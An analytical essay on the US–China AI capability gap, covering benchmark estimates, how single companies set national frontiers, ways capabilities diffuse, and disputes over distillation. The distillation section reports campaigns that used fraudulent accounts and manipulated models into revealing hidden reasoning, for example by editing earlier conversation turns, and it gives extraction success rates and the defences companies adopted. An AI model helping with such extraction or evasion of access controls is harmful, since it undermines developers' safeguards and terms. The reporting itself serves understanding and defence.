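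Even the 56% measures something different from what CAISI measures. People vote on answers to their own questions. Both models answer many of these well, so the choice may come down to tone or layout. A user also can't easily tell which of two long programs has a hidden fault. The leaderboard is good evidence that ordinary users would have noticed little difference between the best American and Chinese chatbots in March, but much weaker evidence of whose models can automate a week of engineering.

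Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company, has also published estimates of the gap as a percentage. ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (July 2026) reports that Chinese models trailed by 9% in May and 6% in June, after an average of 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months. The article mentions LiveBench, a public leaderboard that combines scores in several subjects. China Daily reported in October that the gap had fallen to around 3% with the release of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, but didn't explain which tests the number came from.

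If Bloomberg's figures are based on the share of questions answered correctly, they have a true zero and are better than the Stanford percentage. But they are still misleading near the top of the scale. A model that gets 94 questions out of 100 right is 3% behind one that gets 97, but it makes twice as many mistakes. The number of mistakes matters more in a long task, where one mistake can spoil everything that follows.

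### Why the results disagree

Developers choose which results to publish. DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old, but CAISI found a lag of eight months. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Moonshot chose 35 results to publish for Kimi K3. According to scaling01, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but it beat Claude Fable 5, the best American model, on only 12.

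Chinese and American companies both choose their own tests, which would matter less if all tests gave similar results. But a model's scores on public tests may overstate its ability, because its training data may contain the questions or its developer may have trained it on very similar ones. Held-out tests, whose questions are kept private, rule out the first problem and make the second less likely. Training on another model's outputs could also make a model's scores uneven across tests.

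But secrecy cannot be the whole explanation, because Chinese models also do badly on CTF-Archive and ExploitBench, which are both public. Like the held-out tests, these two are hard enough that models still have plenty of room to improve. There is almost no room left on the three mathematics tests in CAISI's table. OTIS-AIME-2025 has 30 questions, so GPT-5.5's three-point lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro amounts to one question. A model that could solve far harder problems would score no better on a saturated test like this. If a comparison includes many saturated tests, any two good models will seem nearly equal.

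The size of the gap also depends on which subjects are tested. In CAISI's table, DeepSeek V4 Pro is level with American models two months older in mathematics, and perhaps ahead of them, but in hacking it scored 32%, the same as GPT-5.4 mini, a small and cheap American model. CAISI counts hacking as one fifth of the total, which is reasonable for a security agency.

A model's score can also depend on how long it may work. CAISI allowed up to a million tokens per task on PortBench and CTF-Archive, and half a million on SWE-Bench Verified, with each token a model reads counting as less than a full token. CAISI thinks such limits partly explain why its SWE-Bench scores tend to be lower than other testers'. To check whether limits affected its own conclusions, UK AISI repeated the short hacking tasks with 20 times as many tokens, and the Chinese models still matched the same American ones.

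The same number of tokens costs much less with some models than with others. A full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the price of one run with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek's model. Some of those extra attempts might succeed where the first failed. Kimi K3, for example, completed the network once in ten tries. A comparison at equal cost would probably show a smaller gap, though extra attempts do not help with a step that the model cannot do at all.

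In the capability tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, the testers switched off the outer safeguards on the American models. This is the right way to measure how capable a country's best models are. But ordinary customers get the versions with safeguards, which refuse some of the same tasks, so for them the gap in hacking ability is smaller than the published one.

Critics of CAISI object more broadly that it is part of a government that is competing with China and has an interest in showing that American models are better and that Chinese companies exaggerate. CAISI also created PortBench, one of its most damaging tests, and outsiders can't inspect the questions. CAISI replies that it fixed the whole suite of tests in advance and did not pick them by their results. It also downloaded the Chinese models, ran them on its own servers with the developers' recommended settings, and reproduced some of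 the developers' published scores to check its set-up. For GLM-5.2, it used Z.ai's own prompt in mathematics, which raised the scores by 5 to 10%.

Fixing the suite in advance stops a tester from dropping the tests that China wins. The tester can still choose subjects in which China was already known to be weak, and fixing the suite doesn't let anyone check PortBench. The better reason to believe CAISI is that others have found similar lags. In April, CAISI put the lag at eight months, and scores from Epoch AI, which is not a government body, implied five to eight. In July, UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short hacking tasks, the same lag CAISI found in hacking overall. The UK result is somewhat weaker support because Britain is an American ally and the two institutes work together.

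### Whether the gap is growing

Chinese models lost ground to American ones in the second half of 2025. The best Chinese score on Epoch's index rose by less than one point between July and December, while the best American score rose by six. CAISI also saw slow progress in China at the time. It judged Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November, to be the most capable Chinese model so far but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1.

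At a conference at Tsinghua University in January 2026, researchers from Alibaba, Tencent and leading startups put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Google DeepMind within three to five years below 20%, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. One speaker thought even that might be too optimistic. Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, said that the gap "may be widening", Egypt Independent reported. The researchers had commercial reasons to say the opposite, which makes their judgement more credible. However, most of them were discussing whether Chinese companies would overtake American ones, not how far behind they were.

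The lag shortened over the next six months. On Epoch's index, it went from 7.5 months in December to 4.4 when Kimi K3 appeared, after a long period near eight. UK AISI's range for hacking, CAISI's overall estimate and Bloomberg's percentage also fell. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* presented CAISI's May report as evidence that China was losing ground, but the report describes a lead that tends to stay at roughly eight months. With American scores rising faster than before, a steady lag in months means a growing gap in scores, so the headline was defensible if it referred to scores.

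By October some Chinese estimates were very optimistic. Zhang Yaqin, who founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, told China Daily that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and was now two to three months behind. Both figures conflict with Epoch's record, in which the lag has never exceeded 14 months since 2023 and was 4.4 months even on the day Kimi K3 came out. In the same article Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, more carefully judged Chinese models broadly comparable in basic abilities but weaker in demanding reasoning and tool use, which is close to what CAISI's table shows.

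American models have improved quickly since then. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 on Epoch's index in June, and Claude Fable 5.2 set the current record of 174 in November, a gain of 11.5 points in five months, about twice the usual rate. Kimi K3's score of 157.3 is nearly 17 points below the record, but K3 is an older model, so the difference does not measure the gap on a single date.

Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware, 27 November) that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind American ones, citing export controls, immature Chinese chip systems and a crackdown on distillation. It is unclear who first produced the nine-month figure. That figure is the upper end of a forecast, so it is not comparable to Epoch's or CAISI's measurements.

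An American model first passed Kimi K3's Epoch score on 5 March. If no Chinese model has beaten K3 since July, the lag reached nine months on 5 December. The true figure is probably lower, because Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version, is far better than K3 at long tasks on a computer. A Chinese model that scored 162.5, five points more than K3, would match Claude Fable 5 and bring the lag back to six months.

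## How one company's progress changes its country's position

A single company could shorten China's lag by about three months in a day by releasing that model, even if no other Chinese developer made any progress. This is because a national frontier is defined by the best model in the country.

### The best model sets the frontier

Let c₁(t), c₂(t), …, cₙ(t) be the capabilities of the best models that a country's n companies have produced by date t. The national frontier is the largest of these numbers:

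F(t) = max(c₁(t), c₂(t), …, cₙ(t))

Suppose a country's three AI companies score 100, 96 and 90. If the weakest releases a model that scores 104, the country's frontier rises by 4 points, even though the other two haven't improved. If the two weaker companies instead improve to 99 and 98, the country's AI industry is stronger, but its frontier is still 100.

A company's marginal contribution is how much lower its country's frontier would be if the company had never existed. For the leader, this is the gap between its best model and the best model from any other company in the country, and for every other company it is zero. In the example, the company with 104 points contributes 4. The former leader contributed 4 the day before and now contributes nothing, although it is still useful as a backup.

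DeepSeek V4 Pro is a real example. On the chart in CAISI's May report, it stands about 200 points above the previous Chinese best, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which means roughly three times the odds of solving a given task. The American rate of progress converts those points into months:

1. CAISI found that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, so GPT-5 gets V4 Pro's score of 800.
2. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months after GPT-5, scored 1,260. The American frontier therefore gained 460 points in eight months, or 57.5 a month.
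3. At that rate, 200 points take 200 / 57.5 ≈ 3.5 months.

By this estimate, China's lag would have been between 11 and 12 months without DeepSeek's release, instead of eight.

The estimate is rough. V4 Pro's score has a margin of error of 28 points, and if Kimi K2.5's is similar, the release was worth anything from 2.8 to 4.2 months. A more serious problem is that the calculation uses American companies' speed after GPT-5, while the time lag depends on how long they took to get from 600 points to 800, which happened before GPT-5. If they were slower then, DeepSeek's release was worth more than three and a half months. However, Kimi K2.5 may not have been the closest other Chinese model. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in the same month as V4 Pro, and it scores 3.4 points above K2.5 on Epoch AI's own index. Measured against K2.6, DeepSeek's contribution would probably be smaller.

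### Few companies or many

A country with many good developers should depend less on any one of them. Suppose n equally good companies each draw a capability at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The n draws cut the line from 0 to 1 into n + 1 pieces, and by symmetry each piece has the same average length, 1/(n + 1). The top piece runs from the best company's capability to 1, so that capability averages n/(n + 1). The next piece down is the best company's lead over the second, so the leader's average marginal contribution is 1/(n + 1).

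| Companies | Average of the best | Average of the second | Loss if the best disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 6 | 0.857 | 0.714 | 0.143 |
| 12 | 0.923 | 0.846 | 0.077 |

Losing its top company sets a country back more than three times as far if it has three companies as if it has twelve. If the country with twelve lost six at random, the best of the remaining six would still average 0.857.

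This result depends on the ceiling at 1, because the highest of many draws cluster just below it. If exceptional results are rare but have no upper limit, extra companies may not help in the same way. With an exponential distribution, for example, the leader's average lead over the second company is the same however many companies compete. The result also requires independent draws, but real companies often share suppliers.

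### DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and science, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), a Bank of Italy study. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1-preview, about 27 times as much.

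The widely reported cost of R1, less than $6 million, covers only the final training. Training DeepSeek's base model cost $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours of chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The reinforcement learning that turned the base model into R1 cost about $294,000. Neither sum includes researchers' salaries or the earlier research and trial experiments, so DeepSeek's total spending was higher. The company has not published that total.

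It is fairer to compare DeepSeek's $5.576 million with the compute costs of other training runs, which Stanford's AI Index estimates at $79 million for GPT-4, $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. If DeepSeek's own figures are right, its run cost far less than any of these, but later analysts have questioned those figures.

Investors took several days to react. Between 24 and 27 January, after the first data on R1's popularity had come out, Nvidia lost 17% of its value. Investors reasoned that if a company could train a model this good so cheaply, the world would need fewer AI chips than they had assumed. President Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry. The fears about chips proved wrong, at least over the following year. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter to April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter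 a year later, as cheaper tokens led people to use many more of them.

DeepSeek's lead within China lasted six months at most. By July 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B had the best Chinese score on Epoch AI's index. When Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking took the lead in November, CAISI saw it as a sign of "growing depth" in China's AI sector. China kept the gains DeepSeek had made after other Chinese companies overtook it.

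### GLM-5.2

CAISI judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026, was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at the time. But it improved China's position only slightly in most subjects, because China already had DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was released about two months earlier and was almost as good. The two models scored within about two points of each other on each of CAISI's seven tests of software, science and mathematics, and DeepSeek's scored higher on two of them. The clearest difference was in hacking, where GLM-5.2 solved 39% of the tasks in CTF-Archive and DeepSeek's model solved an estimated 32%.

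Z.ai had revenue of only $105 million in 2025. It listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a valuation of $7 billion, and by mid-July it was worth about $65 billion. Its GLM-5.2 model drew comparisons in Silicon Valley with the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI, ABC News reports, but Moonshot overtook it after 30 days.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion weights, about four times as many as R1, and scored 57 on Artificial Analysis's general index. Codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* lists the next open-weight model, GLM-5.2, at 51.1. Unless a closed Chinese model scored between them, China's best score would have been about six points lower without Moonshot.

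Moonshot's K3 also advanced the Chinese frontier in hacking. UK AISI and CAISI found that K3 got six steps further on average than GLM-5.2 on the simulated company network, so this one release closed about a third of the gap between GLM-5.2 and the best American models.

Besides its access to Blackwell chips abroad, Moonshot relies heavily on a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia chips that Alibaba supplies through its cloud service. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reports that sources identified the chips as H200s, and that Alibaba denied this but did not dispute the arrangement.

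K3 was cheaper than its American rivals, but by much less than R1 had been. Taboga reports that running all the tests in Artificial Analysis's index cost $2,437 with K3, $3,443 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $5,631 with Claude Fable 5. The gap in price per token was wider, but K3 used about twice as many tokens as a typical model. The differences in test costs are much smaller than the one Alvin Graylin, a technology specialist, described in DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), where he said customers would not pay "10 to 20 times more" for a slightly better American model.

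Broad share indices fell by almost the same amount after both releases, but the worst losses were in different places:

| Price change | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not yet listed | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | not yet listed | −17.1% |

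Taboga argues that R1 changed investors' expectations about the demand for chips, while K3 was a new competitor for companies that sell similar models and have little else to sell. Alibaba and Tencent also develop models, but they have large businesses in other fields and lost little. If Taboga is right, investors saw K3 partly as bad news for other Chinese companies, although newspapers presented it as a success for China.

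It is hard to tell how much of the July fall K3 caused. Towfighi and Isidore, reporting for CNN, linked the fall to K3's release, but investors were already selling chip shares, and fighting between the United States and Iran had flared up again. South Korea's market was closed on 17 July, but earlier that week its main index had risen 6.2% on one day and fallen 6.4% and 8.9% on two others, according to OPB's *Swings for AI stocks whipsaw markets worldwide, while oil prices keep climbing* (2026).

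Politicians and analysts mostly spoke about China rather than Moonshot. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) quotes Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's technology chief, as saying, "Right now, it's a U.S. versus China question." Trump threatened to block American access to Chinese models in general, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions over alleged intellectual property theft. Beijing called the threats "technological bullying".

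According to Shen (2026), in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, Fedasiuk wrote that the gap between the United States and China, which had been six to eight months, had shrunk to "a matter of weeks". That overstated China's progress, since K3's score on Epoch's index put it more than four months behind.

No Chinese rival quickly overtook K3, and the companies reported to have passed it by mid-September were all American. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and by October Z.ai and DeepSeek had both moved up the leaderboards, according to *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026).

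### Kimi K3.1 Pro

On 23 October Moonshot AI released K3.1 Pro, again advancing the Chinese frontier. The company gave the model extra post-training on hundreds of kinds of task, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the model scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's index, second in the world. K3, a weaker model, had scored 57 in July, so the index seems to have become harder in between, and only the rankings are comparable.

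Moonshot deliberately limited K3.1 Pro's hacking ability amid growing concern about Chinese models and cybersecurity. The new model may therefore have moved China forward in coding but not in hacking. The limit could not lower China's hacking frontier, because K3's weights were already public.

Within three weeks, K3.1 Pro was competing with newer American flagship models. As of 5 December, Chinese developers have had only six weeks to match K3.1 Pro, and MiniMax's M4 model has been out for one day.

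### When the leading country's best company moves

The American frontier is also set by one company at a time. On the day Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro, Artificial Analysis gave these scores:

| Model | Company | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 55 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 53 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 53 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 53 |

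The United States led the index by three points. Without Anthropic, China would have been first, because all other American companies' models scored below K3.1 Pro. This is only one index on one day, but it shows that a national lead can depend on one company, even in a country with several excellent developers.

One company's progress can also widen an existing gap between countries. In CAISI's tests on ExploitBench, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 57%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 41% and China's GLM-5.2 scored 21%. Mythos Preview put the United States 36 points ahead of China, while GPT-5.5 alone would have put it about 20 points ahead, so one model accounted for nearly half the gap. But on CTF-Archive, the other hacking test, GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview by five points, so Anthropic's model added nothing to the American lead.

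A jump like this does not immediately change the time lag. DeepSeek V4 Pro would have matched GPT-5, then eight months old, even if Mythos Preview had not existed. Similarly, when Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record on Epoch's index in November, Kimi K3 was still level with an American model from March. However, the score gap had widened, and the forward-looking lag had grown because Chinese companies now had further to go.

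If a country's leading company stops improving its models, the effect on the country's position depends on how far behind its other companies are. Suppose the leading American company is 5 points ahead of the second on Epoch's index and pauses, while the second keeps gaining 14 points a year. The top American score would stay flat for just over four months. With a one-point lead, it would stay flat for less than a month. China gains little from one American company's pause unless the other American companies also pause or are far behind.

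Because Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, the national gap looked smaller than it was. CAISI's May chart covers only publicly released models, so it left Mythos Preview out. Anyone who relied on the chart would have underestimated the gap in scores, particularly for turning software flaws into working attacks.

### From one company to a country

China's position since July has relied heavily on Moonshot. The company wants to build a much larger Kimi K4, The Information reports, but would need more of the advanced Nvidia chips that US rules are meant to keep from Chinese firms. If it cannot get them, China's frontier will stay at the level of K3 and K3.1 Pro until another Chinese company passes them. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press that the gap between American and Chinese models was "narrow and fragile", which is consistent with one company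 being able to close it for a few weeks.

Gul argues that China is in a stronger position than this suggests, because dozens of Chinese companies make competitive models and there is "no single point of failure". Gul adds that rivals can't tell which company to watch. The episodes since 2025 partly support this, as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot have each led at some point.

But "dozens" overstates the number of companies that can set the frontier. The six record Chinese scores on Epoch's index between July 2025 and July 2026 all came from those four companies, and three of the six were Moonshot's. In the random-draw example, the average loss from the best company's failure is 0.20 with four companies and 0.25 with three. On this measure, China is only slightly better protected than the United States against the failure of its best company. The other Chinese developers add some protection,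 since one of them might reach the frontier later, as Moonshot did.

The four companies also share risks. Alibaba develops Qwen and is one of Moonshot's largest investors and a major supplier of its chips, so trouble at Alibaba could hold back two of China's best model families at once. New limits on Nvidia chips could hurt nearly everyone. Meituan is less exposed because it trained the 1.6-trillion-parameter LongCat 2.0 on Chinese chips, though LongCat has not been China's most capable model. An analyst named Triolo told Fortune (2026) that training such a model on Chinese chips would have been "inconceivable" in October 2022.

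One company's success can also weaken the domestic rivals its country would rely on if that company faltered. Z.ai was planning a second share listing in Shanghai to raise more money when Moonshot released K3. Z.ai's share price then fell 35%, so selling the same number of new shares would raise 35% less and leave Z.ai with less to spend on its next model. That could make China more dependent on Moonshot.

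Another objection is that many developers have to share too few chips. The random-draw example can include this if a company's capability is its draw between 0 and 1 plus b × log₁₀(its compute), where b is the value of having ten times as much compute. Moving from three companies to twelve raises the average best draw from 0.750 to 0.923, a gain of 0.173. But if the total supply of chips is fixed, each company now has a quarter as much compute, which lowers its capability by 0.602 × b. The country gains only if b is below about 0.29, which means that the quality of a team and its ideas must matter a lot compared with the size of its computers.

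Nobody knows b for Chinese companies, and in practice they don't get equal shares of compute. But Bloomberg reported that some people inside Alibaba were disappointed that Moonshot had built a better model than Alibaba's own team with access to similar resources. If China had given all those chips to Alibaba, the larger and better-known company, the country's best models might have been weaker. On the other hand, if a dozen teams split scarce compute, they may each use it to solve the same problems, and none may have enough for the largest training runs.

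A private company's lead, even a secure one, does not by itself give the state the same capability. Users need more than a model's weights, as Taboga points out. They also need servers, software that lets the model use tools, up-to-date information and people to keep the service running. A government agency that wanted to use K3 on a large scale could run short of computing capacity, as Moonshot did after the launch.

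The Chinese state has strong legal powers over companies, including a 2017 law that requires them to cooperate with its intelligence services. Those powers could give it early access to a model or the help of the engineers who built it. They don't give it exclusive use of K3, because Moonshot published the weights and foreign governments can download them too. Anthropic kept the weights of Mythos Preview private. CAISI tested that model, so at least one US government body had access, though testing a model is very different from using it in an army or an intelligence service.

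## How one company's advance reaches its rivals

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 eleven days after announcing it, so its competitors got a free copy of China's best model. Companies can also learn from a rival's research papers, train on its model's answers, hire its staff or steal its files.

### Five channels

| Channel | What a rival gets | Speed | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | The whole model | Days | Anyone with enough chips, in any country |
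| Published methods | A technique for its next model | Months to a year or more | Developers that pretrain their own models |
| Distillation | Some of a stronger model's skills | Days to collect data, longer to train on it | Developers that are behind |
| Movement of staff | Unpublished know-how | Months | Companies that can hire from the leader |
| Theft of weights | The whole model, even a closed one | Immediate | The thief, if it has enough chips |

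The speeds are rough judgements, and they vary a lot even for published weights. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares five releases. Meta, DeepSeek and OpenAI published the weights of Llama 3.1, R1 and gpt-oss on the day they announced the models, but in 2019 OpenAI took 264 days to publish the largest version of GPT-2.

Published methods spread more slowly, because a developer usually has to build them into a new model. One example is DeepSeek's work on attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to earlier ones. While writing, a model stores data about every token so far, and in a long document this data fills much of the chips' memory. In May 2024 DeepSeek described multi-head latent attention, which stores the data in compressed form. Its V2 model needed 93% less memory for this data than its previous model. Moonshot used the same design in Kimi K2,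 released 14 months later. By November 2025 CAISI rated a version of K2, which DeepSeek's paper had helped Moonshot build, above DeepSeek's own models.

Leading American developers publish much less. Pilz, Heim and Brown note in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. They believe such discoveries now spread mainly when employees change companies. This probably helps domestic rivals more than foreign ones, since employees can change companies more easily than they can move abroad.

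A rival that stole a closed model's weights would have the model at once, without the developer's safeguards. Pilz and colleagues list competitors, governments and terrorist groups as possible thieves. But the main American complaints against Chinese developers in 2026 are about model outputs, not stolen weights.

### Why followers catch up without overtaking

A company that copies nothing can still reach the leader's present level later, because training gets cheaper. Pilz and colleagues note that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They explain the fall with two functions:

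- A company that invests i dollars gets b = f_h(i) operations, where f_h depends on the price of chips.
- Those operations produce a model with performance p = f_a(b), where f_a depends on the quality of the algorithms.

Together, these give p = f_a(f_h(i)). Both functions improve over time, which has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more companies can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance each year, which helps the biggest spenders too.

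Suppose a leader spends $800 million a year on training and a follower spends $50 million. Suppose also that chips and algorithms together become four times as efficient each year, and that performance rises by one point whenever effective compute doubles.

| Year | Leader | Follower | Cost of the leader's year 0 performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | $800 million |
| 1 | 6 | 2 | $200 million |
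| 2 | 8 | 4 | $50 million |
| 3 | 10 | 6 | $12.5 million |

The last column shows the access effect, and the leader's scores show the performance effect. The follower matches each of the leader's models two years later and never overtakes the leader. The earlier formula also gives a lag of log 16 / log 4 = 2 years, where 16 is the ratio of their spending and 4 is the yearly gain in efficiency.

The example assumes constant budgets and equal access to new methods, but Pilz and colleagues point out that the largest developers have raised their spending faster than others and kept some discoveries to themselves. If the leader in the example doubles its spending every year, the follower's lag grows from two years in year 2 to three years in year 5. A ceiling on useful performance helps followers catch up. Software for reading handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, which left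 the leaders almost no room to stay ahead. Without a ceiling, a follower can overtake the leader only by outspending it or finding a better method.

### Will diminishing returns close the gap?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that weaker models will come close to the best even if the leaders' spending grows much faster. They measure performance by loss, which is how badly a model predicts text. Loss falls as compute C rises:

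L(C) = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 is a floor that no model can get below, because text is never fully predictable. The rest shrinks more and more slowly as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues compare a developer that always spends $1,000 with one that starts at $1,000 and multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year. Both benefit from chips that improve 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold, which is close to the fourfold gain in the example above. Their formula gives these results:

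| Year | Growing budget | Its loss above the floor | Fixed budget's loss above the floor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.002 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The difference peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, even though the budget ratio keeps growing. Chinese companies have far more than $1,000, so if the argument is right, they should converge with the leaders sooner.

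The argument assumes that both developers train on the same kind of data, use the same algorithms and keep improving at steady rates, and that loss is a good guide to useful ability. Gundlach and colleagues doubt that their model fits reinforcement learning or training on synthetic data, which have become central to frontier models and can teach a model things that imitating human text cannot. They are also unsure that it fits direct contests, where a tiny advantage may decide who wins. In their data, models that were cheap to run had converged with the best, but the comparison by model size, a rough stand-in for training compute, was inconclusive.

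A follow-up paper, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), shows that whether the gap closes depends on the scale used to measure performance. If the score has an upper limit, as a percentage does, developers with different budgets always converge eventually. If it has no limit, the gap normally lasts unless the score grows more slowly than log(log C), where C is compute. The two-year lag in the earlier example never closed because performance there was a logarithm of compute, which has no limit and grows faster than log(log C).

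Fogelson and colleagues describe two programmers who use AI. One checks the model's work every few hours and only needs each piece to be right, so a cheap model will eventually be good enough. The other wants to hand over longer and longer jobs, and will keep noticing the difference between a cheap model and a better one. The researchers estimate that halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. A leader with a much larger budget could therefore have a lasting advantage in work that needs extreme reliability.

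### What American companies allege

Distillation, which uses a stronger model to help train a weaker one, can let companies that are behind catch up sooner. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, describes four ways to use the stronger model. The stronger model can write training examples, reveal its step-by-step reasoning, clean up other training data, and grade the weaker model's attempts during reinforcement learning.

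Developers often distil their own large models into small ones, and Anthropic calls the practice "widely used and legitimate". The dispute is about training on a competitor's model without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of breaking its terms of service and its ban on use in China by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

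The three companies used Claude for different purposes, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*. DeepSeek used it largely as a grader, Moonshot targeted its reasoning and tool use, and MiniMax, which accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, concentrated on coding and tool use. Distillation can begin almost as soon as a model is released. CNAS reports that when Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

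Other American companies made similar complaints that month. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to get around its access restrictions and collect outputs. Google documented a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its model's reasoning, but did not name the company behind it.

The accusations continued after February. In July Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation that began in the first week of July. The operators manipulated OpenAI's models into reproducing reasoning that the company normally hides. In October Anthropic accused Z.ai of distilling the hacking abilities of leading American models.

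### The official response

On 23 April Kratsios issued a memorandum accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. He accepted that legitimate distillation is an essential part of the field. Under the memorandum, the government is to share information with companies, help them coordinate their defences, and explore ways of holding foreign organisations accountable. The State Department told its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments.

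The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would direct the government to identify and punish those responsible. Congress still had not passed the bill by mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged it to do so. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reports on a milder proposal from October for NIST, the federal standards institute, to help companies counter foreign campaigns.

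Just Security recommends going further. The Commerce Department would first put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed organisations. Sanctions on individuals and on access to cloud computing would follow. If the companies still did not stop, the president would block their property and most dealings with them. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of October, the government had not listed any Chinese developer for distillation. Z.ai was already on the list, but for helping to modernise China's military.

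American companies meanwhile improved their defences. Anthropic stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which had been one way to extract hidden reasoning. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that the company's new methods reduced the amount of harvested data by 90 to 99%. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, points out that neither company can stop a rival from buying conversations that other customers have had with its models.

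### The Chinese reply

China has warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain its models, Martindale reports. A fuller answer came in May from a research centre at a Shanghai university. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) makes three main arguments:

- Training on a stronger model's outputs is standard practice. Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley built the early chatbots Alpaca and Vicuna this way, with material from OpenAI's models.
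- American companies apply a double standard. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.
- Chinese progress comes from original work. Distillation cannot transfer inventions such as DeepSeek's attention designs, and reinforcement learning now matters more.

The centre concludes that American claims about China's dependence "do not hold up under technical and factual scrutiny". Its first argument is correct about the technique, but the centre never disputes the complaint about false accounts. Its second may show hypocrisy but is irrelevant to how much Chinese companies gained. Its third is the strongest, because a model's answers do not show how its developer built it, and Chinese developers have published methods that were clearly their own.

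The American companies also have interests at stake. Seth (2026) reports in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that distillation lets competitors undercut them, and that Anthropic cited it while calling for tighter export controls.

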